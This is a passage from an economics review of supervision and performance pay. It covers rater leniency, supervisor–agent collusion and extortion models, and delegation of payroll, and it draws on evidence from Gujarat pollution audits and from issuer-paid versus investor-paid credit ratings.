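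Evidence on social ties points more directly to kindness. Bol (2011) found that subjective ratings at a large Dutch bank were lenient, and Letina and colleagues report that this leniency depended on the strength of the manager's relationship with the employee. Other research, reviewed in *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016), found that supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had wanted to hire and were more lenient when they had to give feedback in person. But Bol also found that leniency could improve performance up to a point, which the simple model of kindness does not explain.

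A generous rater may also be a good manager. At the Scandinavian company, supervisors differed widely in how they rated similar employees. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange estimate that moving to a higher-rating supervisor raised an employee's rating by 30% on average. One year under such a supervisor raised later earnings at the firm by a total of 6% to 12% of a year's pay. A research brief on the study, CCP's *Supervisors and performance systems* (2017), concludes that the differences between supervisors plausibly reflect productivity. Forcing grades onto a curve would correct an injustice if the high raters were merely lenient, but the brief warns that it would make it harder for good supervisors to get the best from their staff.

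### Lenient and severe errors

In a laboratory in Rome, Marchegiani and colleagues tested whether undeserved rewards discourage effort as much as undeserved refusals. The 84 participants, mostly students, counted how often the digit 1 appeared in tables of 50 digits. After a ten-minute trial, each received a personal target for 40 minutes of work, set at 90% of their trial pace. Reaching it was supposed to earn them €6.60.

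Each participant said in advance whether they would do the task under each of three contracts, and a random draw then decided which contract applied. The fair contract involved no errors in assigning the reward. Under the severe contract, a participant who reached the target had an 80% chance of not getting the reward. Under the lenient one, a participant who skipped the task had an 80% chance of getting it anyway. Working raised a participant's average earnings by €1.32 under either biased contract, so people who care only about average earnings should find the two equally discouraging.

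| Guaranteed payment | Participants | Would work, fair | Would work, severe | Would work, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 82.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| €5.28 | 44 | 90.9% | 54.5% | 70.5% |

Both kinds of error reduced effort, but severe errors reduced it more. Marchegiani and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Under the severe contract, working means hoping for a reward and probably losing it, while skipping the task involves no disappointment. Under the lenient contract, working makes the reward certain, while skipping the task leaves it to chance. They add that fear of regret would produce the same pattern. A computer made the errors at announced odds, so the experiment excludes any resentment or gratitude a human supervisor might provoke.

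They conclude that it is better to err on the lenient side, but this ignores the cost to whoever pays. With no guaranteed payment, carrying out everyone's choices would have cost an average of €6.11 per participant under the lenient contract and €0.43 under the severe one. The fair contract would have cost €5.45 and persuaded more people to work than either. The reward was also fixed in advance. An employer who could raise it might recover some of the effort lost under a severe contract and still pay less than under a lenient one.

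## Bribes, threats and control of the payroll

A supervisor who feels no kindness towards the designer may still approve a bad site if the designer bribes him. The designer stands to lose a bonus of 24, so he would pay up to 24 to have a bad verdict hidden. A supervisor on a fixed fee gains more from even a small bribe than from telling the truth. Economists call this kind of hidden agreement collusion, and the owner has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

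### What honesty costs

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal version 1986) set out the standard model, which has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In the main example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults to the firm. If the firm could see every payment between the two, a fixed salary would keep the engineer honest, and the firm could base the worker's pay on the report. But if they can pay each other secretly, they gain by reporting too few faults and sharing the extra pay. If the firm can also observe only that the parts have arrived, the engineer is useless to it.

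Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a public accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers. An auditor's hope of keeping a client can also act as a hidden payment. But some cases involve cash. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, quote a fraud examiner's account of supervisors who signed time cards for fictitious overtime and took a share of the wages.

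The owner can prevent such deals fairly simply if the information is hard, for example if every bad site leaves a crash log. She pays the designer 24 unless the supervisor hands over a log, in which case the supervisor gets the 24 instead. The designer cannot profitably offer a bribe of more than 24, so the supervisor has no reason to accept one. When the designer works, a log turns up one time in five. The supervisor's rewards therefore cost 4.8 on average, and the owner keeps 16.

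She would burn the same 4.8 if she judged the site herself, for a similar reason. Her total cost is again 24 whatever the report, but now she keeps it constant to stop the supervisor and the designer from jointly gaining from a false good report.

However, an owner with a supervisor can do better when bribes lose value in the transfer. Suppose half of any bribe is lost, perhaps because the designer has to pay in favours that the supervisor values at half their cost to him. His 24 is then worth only 12 to the supervisor, so a reward of 12 is enough, the average cost falls to 2.4 and the owner keeps 18.4. The cost of money burning does not fall in this way. The reward can also replace part of the supervisor's fee. A supervisor who wants 5 on average to take the job would accept 0.2 for certain plus an average of 4.8 in rewards, and her honesty would cost nothing extra. Tirole's supervisor dislikes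 risk, though, and would want more than 5 if most of her pay depended on finding crashes.

The owner could let the bribes happen. If the supervisor demanded the full 24 for deleting a log, the designer would still end up with nothing after a bad site, so he would still work, and the owner would pay out 24 every time. Paying the supervisor officially leaves everyone in the same position. This is the idea behind the collusion-proofness principle. A principal who can foresee a side deal can write its result into the official contract, so she need not consider contracts that lead to bribery. Official payment is cheaper if bribes lose value in the transfer or if the supervisor is a poor bargainer. If she deleted the log for 12, the designer would keep half his bonus after a bad site, and the bonus would have to rise to 48 to make him work.

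The cost disappears if the evidence comes from good work. Suppose good sites pass a security test that nobody can fake, and the owner pays the designer only when the supervisor produces the certificate. After a failed test, the designer has no reason to bribe the supervisor, because she has no certificate to give him. She could threaten to hide a genuine certificate, but she would gain nothing by hiding it, and a cent would be enough to make her hand it over. The owner keeps 20.8, as in the benchmark. Angelucci and Russo credit this result to a 2000 paper by Anke Kessler.

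### When the reward invites threats

Rewarding a supervisor for unfavorable reports is dangerous when the supervisor needs no proof. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) compares two police officers who are rewarded for convictions. The reward makes an officer who stops a drunk driver less willing to take a bribe, but it gives an officer who watches for drivers running red lights a reason to accuse drivers who stopped.

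If the website supervisor's verdict is only an opinion, a reward of 24 for bad reports will stop bribes, but she will then call every site bad or extort money from the designer by threatening to do so. The designer ends up with nothing even after making a good site, so he does not work.

Khalil and colleagues study a case between hard and soft information. In their model, the supervisor can hide evidence alone but needs the agent's help to forge it, as when a driver and a laboratory worker swap a blood sample. In the website example, the designer could help the supervisor fake the security certificate.

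If the owner pays only for certificates, the supervisor and designer will fake one after every failure. The owner could reward the supervisor for reporting failures, but the supervisor could then collect the reward by hiding a genuine pass. Whether the site passed or failed, the supervisor could either report a failure and take the reward or sell the designer a pass. The designer would therefore have to pay the supervisor the same price in both cases, and would gain nothing from careful work.

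The owner does better to offer the supervisor no reward and let the bribes happen. After a genuine pass, the supervisor gains nothing by hiding it, so the designer keeps his whole bonus. After a failure, he has to buy a fake certificate, and the bribe acts as a fine for bad work. The result depends on how hard a bargain the supervisor drives, because the designer's incentive is only as large as the bribe:

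| Share of the bonus that the supervisor takes after a failure | Bonus needed | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 24 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 32 | 8 |
| Half | 48 | a loss of 8 |

The owner always pays the bonus because every site ends up with a certificate. The collusion-proofness principle fails here because any payment she makes to prevent bribery makes extortion profitable.

In the model of Khalil and colleagues, the agent dislikes risk and the supervisor can find proof of idleness as well as proof of good work. The principal can prevent both bribery and extortion by paying the agent as much after an inconclusive check as after proof of good work, and rewarding the supervisor only for proof of idleness. But an idle agent who escapes detection also gets the high wage. Khalil and colleagues prove that the principal does better to tolerate bribes after inconclusive checks, unless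 the agent has all the bargaining power. She should never tolerate extortion, because it takes money from agents who did what she wanted.

This ranking depends on the supervisor being the only source of evidence. In a 2001 model by Polinsky and Shavell, honest outside enforcers can detect corruption, and the best policy is sometimes to fight bribery and tolerate extortion, for example when there are few opportunities to frame innocent people. Khalil and colleagues also find that extortion matters less when the agent has good alternatives, because the principal must then pay him well whatever the supervisor reports. They suggest this helps explain why extortion is mainly a problem in poorer countries, where evidence also tends to be softer, but they do not test this.

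### Agreeing before the work starts

Angelucci and Russo find that when the supervisor can report anything without the designer's help, her reports are worthless if side deals take place only after the work is done. By then, the most profitable report and the most effective threat depend on the payments on offer, not on what she saw. This result relies on the harsh assumption that a supervisor who earns the same whatever she reports may still threaten to condemn a good site. If she told the truth whenever a lie gained her nothing, the owner could again offer her no reward and let the designer's bribes serve as fines.

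Deals made in advance look even more dangerous. Under the contract with the crash log, the owner pays out 24 whatever happens. The supervisor and the designer could agree that the designer will do nothing and the supervisor will not look, which saves the designer the 12 that effort costs and leaves them 24 to share. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add such agreements to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore the agreements if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

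Angelucci and Russo show that early deals can even help the principal, provided that the pair's joint income depends on a public result. Suppose a visitor counter reaches its target with probability 0.8 if the designer works and 0.2 if he does not. A contract based on the counter alone needs a bonus of 20, which costs the owner 16 on average. She now adds a supervisor who finds out for certain whether he is working three times in four, and otherwise learns nothing. Half of any side payment disappears on the way. The formulas of Angelucci and Russo give this contract:

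| Visits | Supervisor's report | Designer gets | Supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below target | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Target reached | He worked, or she could not tell | 16 | 2 |
| Target reached | He was idle | 4 | 2 |

Before the work starts, the supervisor can propose to treat the designer fairly but take everything he earns if she catches him idle. He then expects 0.8 × 16 − 12 = 0.8 if he works. If he is idle, he keeps his pay only when the target is reached and she has learned nothing, so idling is worth 0.2 × 0.25 × 16 = 0.8 to him. He is therefore just willing to work, and she earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

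Alternatively, she could let him be idle and share the proceeds. The target would then be reached only one time in five, so her own pay would average 0.4 and his 3.2. He would insist on keeping 0.8, because he could get that much by refusing the deal and doing nothing. Half of the remaining 2.4 would be lost in the transfer to her, so she would again earn 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. A slightly higher reward makes her prefer that he works. The owner pays 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 on average, 1.6 less than with the counter alone, even though no report is verifiable.

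All of this saving comes from the value that side payments lose in transfer. If they lost none, the supervisor would need 4 instead of 2 when the target is reached, and the owner would pay 16, the same as without a supervisor.

Angelucci and Russo conclude that a principal who relies on soft information should appoint the supervisor before the work begins, but that the timing makes no difference when there is hard evidence of good work. Their advice conflicts with the usual warning against long relationships between supervisors and those they supervise. Tirole argues that such relationships help people enforce hidden agreements, which he thinks explains the use of consulting firms and of civil servants who move from post to post. Using a 2011 model, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet similarly recommend different supervisors before and after an accident. Angelucci and Russo point out that in that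 model both chances to collude come after the agent has chosen his effort, so an early supervisor cannot influence it. Early appointment therefore makes sense if the supervisor shares in a public result, but otherwise it mostly allows more time to arrange a deal.

### Who should control the designer's pay?

If the supervisor can undo the official pay rule with side payments, the owner might as well give her payroll authority. The owner would pay the supervisor one sum to cover both of them, and the supervisor would hire the designer, decide what he earns and keep the rest. This would combine performance assessment and reward again, one level down.

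Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, find that the principal loses nothing by letting the supervisor set the agent's pay. In their model, the agent has private information about his production cost, not his effort. The supervisor sees a signal of that cost but cannot prove what she saw, and the principal sees neither the cost nor the signal.

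*Collusion and Delegation under Information Control* (Asseyer, 2020) gives an example of how delegation can work, rescaled here for the website. The site is worth 25 to the owner and costs the designer 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, but only the designer knows which. Without a supervisor, the owner's best plan is to offer 10, which the designer accepts a third of the time, so she gains 5 on average. With an honest supervisor who knew the cost, she could pay exactly that and would gain 15, 5 or nothing, an average of 6.7. A corrupt supervisor who knew the cost would be useless to her, because the supervisor and the designer would ask for the highest price she was willing to pay.

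Now suppose the supervisor can tell whether the designer's cost is 20, but cannot tell 10 from 30. The owner pays her 20 for a finished site, from which she must pay the designer, and charges her 10 if there is no site. If she knows the cost is 20, she offers 20 and breaks even. Otherwise she offers 10. If the designer's cost is 10, he accepts and she gains 10. If it is 30, he refuses and she loses 10, so on average she breaks even again. The owner gains 5 from each finished site and receives 10 when there is none, which also averages 6.7. The designer cannot bribe the supervisor to offer more, because any increase comes out of her own pocket.

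The supervisor's partial ignorance helps the principal by making it harder for the supervisor and agent to collude. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the supervisor's information does not help the principal if it is worthless or perfect, and that the best precision lies somewhere between.

They also explain why direct contracts with the agent offer no advantage in their model. Such contracts only add the ability for the principal to guarantee the agent some income if he refuses the supervisor's side deal. A generous guarantee makes the supervisor less concerned with limiting what the agent gets, so the two cooperate more efficiently against the principal. The principal therefore wants to leave the agent as little as possible, and a supervisor who controls the agent's pay will do that anyway.

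Angelucci and Russo reach the opposite conclusion. Under their central contract, a report of idleness cuts the designer's official pay from 16 to 4. If the owner pays only the supervisor, the designer gets nothing from her whatever the report, so neither he nor the supervisor has any reason to resist the report that earns the highest payment. The supervisor always makes that report, so the owner can base her payments only on the visitor counter. She must pay 20 when the target is reached, or 16 on average, compared with 14.4 under the central contract. Of the 16, the supervisor pays the designer 12 and keeps 4, which is the rent the designer would have earned if the owner had paid him on the counter alone.

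The models differ in several ways at once:

| | Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | Angelucci and Russo |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent hides | His cost | His effort |
| Supervisor's attitude to risk | Dislikes it | Indifferent |
| Can the supervisor lose money? | Yes | No |
| When side deals take place | After the agent knows his cost and before he produces | Before he chooses his effort, or after |
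| What hampers side deals | The supervisor does not know his cost | Money disappears on the way |
| Delegating the payroll | As good as central contracts | Worse |

In a 1998 model by Baliga and Sjöström, cited by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, delegation does as well as central contracting even though effort is hidden and nobody's pay can fall below a floor. Angelucci and Russo say their own result differs because the supervisor in their model only supervises, whereas the colluding parties in models like Baliga and Sjöström's do almost identical productive work.

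In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, a supervisor's value depends on how much she dislikes risk. If she does not mind it, she is as useful as if the principal saw the clue directly, because the principal can use rewards and fines to remove any reason for her to lie. The more she dislikes risk, the more expensive this becomes, and in the limit her information is worthless. But at every level of risk aversion, the principal does equally well with or without delegating pay to the supervisor.

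The supervisor's ability to bear a loss matters more. In the example with three costs, the supervisor has to pay 10 when the designer refuses. If the supervisor had no money, the owner would gain only 5 from each finished site and nothing otherwise. That averages 3.3, which is less than the owner would gain without a supervisor. Asseyer studies a principal who can also choose what the supervisor learns. He finds that delegation is best unless the supervisor can afford only small losses and the product is valuable to the principal, in which case central contracts are better.

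Side deals made before contracting also weaken the case for delegation, though in a different way from those of Angelucci and Russo. Asseyer reports that in a 2019 model by Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, delegation is strictly worse when the supervisor and the agent can reach an agreement before either accepts the principal's contract. Gorkem Celik showed in 2009 that delegation can also be worse when there are three possible costs instead of two.

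The case for delegation is therefore fairly narrow. A principal who deals with both parties can always copy the result of delegation, so delegation can at best do equally well. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find one advantage in delegation, which is that it removes some unwanted outcomes in which the agent gains from what the supervisor would infer if the agent refused a side deal. But they add that central contracts are better when side deals are hard to enforce or the supervisor is probably honest.

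### Dividing what the assessors know

If a supervisor's power to collude comes from what she knows, the owner can limit it by dividing that knowledge among several supervisors. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) shows that splitting the monitoring of a firm among several regulators can make it cheaper to prevent them from colluding with the firm.

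For example, suppose the designer's bonus falls from 24 to 8 after one proven fault and to nothing after two. A single supervisor with proof of both faults could charge the designer 24 to hide them, so the owner would have to pay her that much to report them. Now suppose two supervisors each inspect half the site, without knowing what the other has found. If one of them hides a fault, the designer gains 16 if the other half is sound, but only 8 if the other supervisor reports a fault there. A supervisor who wants to be sure the designer will accept can therefore ask for only 8, and the owner can match that. The owner then pays 8 instead of 16 when one fault is reported, and 16 instead of 24 when two are.

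Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making safe offers of this kind, which the agent will accept whatever his circumstances. A supervisor who is willing to gamble might demand 16 and hope that the other half is sound. The example also fails if the two supervisors share their information.

The principal can also randomize payments. In a 2018 model by Ortner and Chassang, as Asseyer describes it, this gives the monitor and the agent different information when they bargain over a bribe. The randomness costs the principal nothing if she cares only about averages.

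### Hiding who reported

An agent can spend less by threatening a witness than by bribing one, because he never has to carry out a threat that works. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study a principal who hears from a monitor who saw what the agent did, and must then decide whether to intervene against the agent, for instance by investigating him. The agent sees whether the principal intervenes, but not what the monitor reported.

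In the numerical example, corruption is worth 5 to the agent, and an intervention reduces his payoff by 10 if he is corrupt. The monitor gains 4 from an intervention if she reported the corruption and 1 if she did not. The agent can retaliate, but each unit of harm he does to her reduces his own payoff by 20.

If the principal intervenes only after a report, any intervention proves that the monitor reported the agent. The agent can therefore silence the monitor by threatening her with slightly more than 4 units of harm if the principal intervenes. Because she stays silent, the principal doesn't intervene, and the agent never has to carry out his threat. This fully responsive policy would be ideal if reports were always honest, but here it protects corrupt agents.

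The best policy in the example is to intervene after half of all reports and about 5.2% of silences. A monitor who keeps quiet may now suffer retaliation for an intervention she did not cause. To silence her, the agent has to threaten 4.3 units of harm, and he would lose 87 each time he carried out the threat. He would also lose 10 from each intervention, so his average loss if she stayed silent would be 0.052 × (10 + 87), or about 5, which cancels his gain from corruption. If he let her report, he would also lose 5 on average, because half of all reports lead to an intervention, so he gains nothing from corruption either way.

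The monitor's willingness to speak depends on the ratio between the principal's rates of intervention with and without an accusation. If the principal acted on every accusation instead of half of them, she would have to double her rate of intervention without one to about 10% to give the monitor the same cover, and would investigate twice as many honest agents.

Intimidation also makes complaints hard to interpret, since a lack of complaints could mean either that agents are honest or that people are afraid to report them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that the auction site eBay's feedback system became uninformative for this reason, with 99.1% of ratings positive in one study. They prove that the number of complaints under a single policy is compatible with any amount of corruption.

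Comparing policies is more informative. If the principal raises both rates of intervention and keeps their ratio constant, a monitor's incentive to complain changes only if the agent's behaviour does, so a fall in complaints is evidence of a fall in corruption. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise principals to provide enough cover for complaints to appear, and then to raise both rates in proportion.

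Cover also makes it safer for a malicious monitor to accuse an honest agent, because the agent cannot tell who caused the intervention. Random interventions can even encourage corruption if they hurt honest agents, who then have less to gain from staying honest. When the principal changes the ratio between intervention rates as well as the rates themselves, complaints may fall while corruption rises. Comparisons at a constant ratio still give reliable bounds on the amount of corruption, even if some monitors are malicious.

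The principal also has to stick to the announced odds, although she will be tempted to act on every accusation and never act without one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest randomly scrambling some of the monitors' answers before the principal sees any. She can then respond to every accusation she receives without revealing who made it, because she does not know which ones are real.

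## Evidence from audits, credit ratings and workplaces

Pollution audits and bond ratings provide useful field evidence on these models because both have seen changes in who hires or pays the assessor. Assessment is separate from reward in both, since neither auditors nor rating agencies pay for the rewards that depend on their reports. The assessor's own fee, however, may come from the agent, the principal or someone else. An assessor who depends on the agent's fees has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe, because a harsh report may lose her next year's business.

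### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The principal is the state's pollution control board, which can penalize plants or have their electricity cut off, and the plants are the agents. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The rules allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants and auditors said as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300) would buy a report, less than it cost to take the measurements.

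Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit an audit by a private firm. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

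- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover the measurements, whereas plants under the old system paid about 24,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

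During the experiment, therefore, neither the agent nor the principal paid the fees under the new system. Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system without telling the auditors in advance. The table is derived from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
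| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had usually made plants look barely compliant, perhaps to avoid attention. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

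If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed 65% of the bad readings under the old system and 14% under the new one. In the website example, a supervisor who approved 65% of bad sites would be useless to the owner. The designer would get his bonus with probability 0.93 if he worked and 0.755 if he did not, so the bonus would have to be about 69 to make him work, and the owner would pay 64 on average for work worth 40. With a supervisor who approved 14% of bad sites, a bonus of 27.9 would be enough. The owner would keep 16.9 before paying the supervisor, slightly more than the 16 she could keep by judging the site herself and burning money.

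Plants responded to more truthful audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by Duflo and her colleagues' research network, reports a 28% fall. A few extreme readings account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

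Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board penalized plants. Closure warnings and disconnections from the power supply made up over 70% of its actions when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore faced little risk of a severe penalty, even if its auditor reported honestly.

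### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

The experiment does not isolate how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' payments to auditors, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test each part separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. Without re-checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee without measuring anything. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

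Reported pollution under the new system fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the accuracy bonus began. This timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported far more violations at plants where the central fund paid them, so the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

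Duflo and colleagues compare the re-checks to the secret tests in Rahman's scheme. With the re-checks, nobody has to plant faults, because pollution varies on its own and an auditor who has not measured it cannot be sure of matching the re-check.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, and plants pay a fixed price. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the evaluation, found that the board had still not introduced on-site re-checks. The plant, as agent, therefore pays its assessor but cannot choose or dismiss her. The experiment did not test that combination, and its logic suggests that side payments could undermine it.

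In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. The investors who lend the money are the principal, and the company that issues the bond is the agent. A good rating rewards the company with a lower interest rate, at the investors' expense. Both agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

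In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year at the time. Since Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

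However, higher ratings can also be better informed, because a company may share more private information with an agency it has hired. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. These agencies also became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones.

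Both findings can be true, because being paid by the agent may give the assessor access to information and also make her more lenient. Bias more naturally explains why the increase occurred only for bonds with the most at stake, unless the issuers of those bonds also shared the most information. The evidence for either explanation comes from decisions two companies made half a century ago.

### Borrowers with more to lose

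In a more recent test, the payer stays the same but the cost of a bad report to the agent varies. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. When Walt Disney took out such a loan in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year. A rating agency that cared only about accuracy would ignore these differences in cost.

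When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade it in any quarter, a fall of 26% relative to the average. They were especially reluctant when their own rating decided the interest rate, and more so if the client was potentially profitable. Collusion models like Tirole's predict this pattern, since an agent will give up more to avoid a bad report when the report would cost him more. The agencies need not have taken bribes, because the hope of future fees could have the same effect.

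Companies that expect to do well may choose loans with steep penalties for a downgrade, which could produce the same pattern without any bias. Herpfer and Maturana therefore compared the same loan at different times, after its terms were fixed, and still found the effect. They also found it after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their problems from the agencies.

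S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, and both promised impartial ratings. The settlements had no visible effect on their reluctance to make costly downgrades, which stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the problem. They charged an interest margin about 6% higher when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They also sold such loans sooner and more often, to investors such as mutual funds, which did not demand the same compensation. A principal who knows the assessor is lenient can at least adjust the terms, as these banks did.

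Every rating in this study came from an agency that issuers pay, so the study does not show whether charging investors would be better. On these loans, the lender collects more interest after a downgrade. If the lender paid for the ratings, an agency eager to please it might be too harsh, for the same reason that the website owner calls good sites bad.

### When investors pay

Direct comparisons of issuer-paid and subscriber-paid rating agencies give mixed results. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk, even after allowing for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies' risks more accurately.

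In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, an American agency that charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, so the difference between them must come from something other than who pays, such as their methods or access to information. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping around for the best one, but argues that ending the practice would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

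Comparing agencies side by side may also understate the effect of payment, because the agencies influence one another. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers also volunteer more bad news after Egan-Jones starts covering their companies. But Egan-Jones may choose to cover companies that were about to attract more scrutiny anyway.

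Regulation may also have narrowed the difference. In *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis found that investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings before issuer-paid ones did, but this lead weakened after American reforms between 2002 and 2006.

Investors do not always want accurate ratings either, because a high rating benefits those who own a bond and a low one benefits those who have bet against it. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones partly for falsely stating that it did not know its subscribers' positions.

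Tang, Peytcheva and Li (2018), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, tested how knowing a client's interests affects ratings in an experiment with graduate business students. Each student played a rating analyst and used the output of a rating model to help rate a safer company and a riskier one. The students gave higher ratings if an important client of their agency stood to gain from the company's success, and lower ratings if the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller if the company's other investors were sophisticated. Since the students had no real clients to lose, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

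*Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) finds signs of bias in the ratings of Egan-Jones, which gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, particularly the types that insurers usually buy. American insurers' capital requirements depend on the ratings of their bonds, so they have reason to seek bonds with both a high yield and a good rating. An insurer is the principal in its dealings with borrowers, but it also has to satisfy its own regulator. An agency that pleases the insurer may therefore mislead the regulator.

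Even if investor-paid ratings were more accurate, too few investors might pay for them. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models direct competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but cannot take over the market, partly because other investors free-ride on the subscribers. Bongaerts also concludes that investor-paid ratings reduce welfare because they duplicate work. That conclusion would be weaker if rival agencies improve each other's ratings as much as Xia's results suggest.

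### Two conversations or two people

In the best-known workplace study of "split roles", Herbert Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French recommended a different kind of separation, with pay discussed in one conversation and improvement in another. They studied appraisals at General Electric and published their findings in 1965, later reprinted as Meyer, Kay and French (1981), *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal*. They complained that everybody talked and wrote about appraisal but hardly anybody had tested it scientifically. They concluded that criticism in appraisal interviews made employees defensive, and that employees improved more when they and their managers agreed on specific goals.

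Meyer and colleagues wanted to separate the roles of judge and coach, but the same manager could keep both. Separating these roles does not change who pays the reward. If the website owner discusses the quality of the site in March and the bonus in June, she still saves 24 in June by calling the site bad. For a middle manager, judging and paying are already separate because the shareholders pay the bonuses, and holding two meetings instead of one does not change that. A study of separate conversations therefore cannot test what happens when one person judges and another pays.

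Holding two conversations could still make the first one more honest, provided that nothing the owner says while coaching the designer in March affects the bonus. She then has no financial reason to hide what she thinks. But if the designer can remind her in June that she praised the site, she has a reason to withhold praise in March.

Frank coaching is not always desirable, though. Meyer and colleagues' advice better suits a worker who is still learning how talented he is, as in Zábojník's model, than one who works less hard after good news, as in Fuchs's model.

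A laboratory experiment could instead randomly assign whether the rater or somebody else pays the bonus, while keeping the workers' task and the raters' imperfect signal the same. MacLeod, Valle Lara and Zehnder studied only principals who paid the bonus themselves, and Marchegiani and colleagues had a computer make the errors, so neither experiment provides this comparison. Tang and colleagues came closer by varying the interests of an assessor's client, but their raters did not pay rewards.

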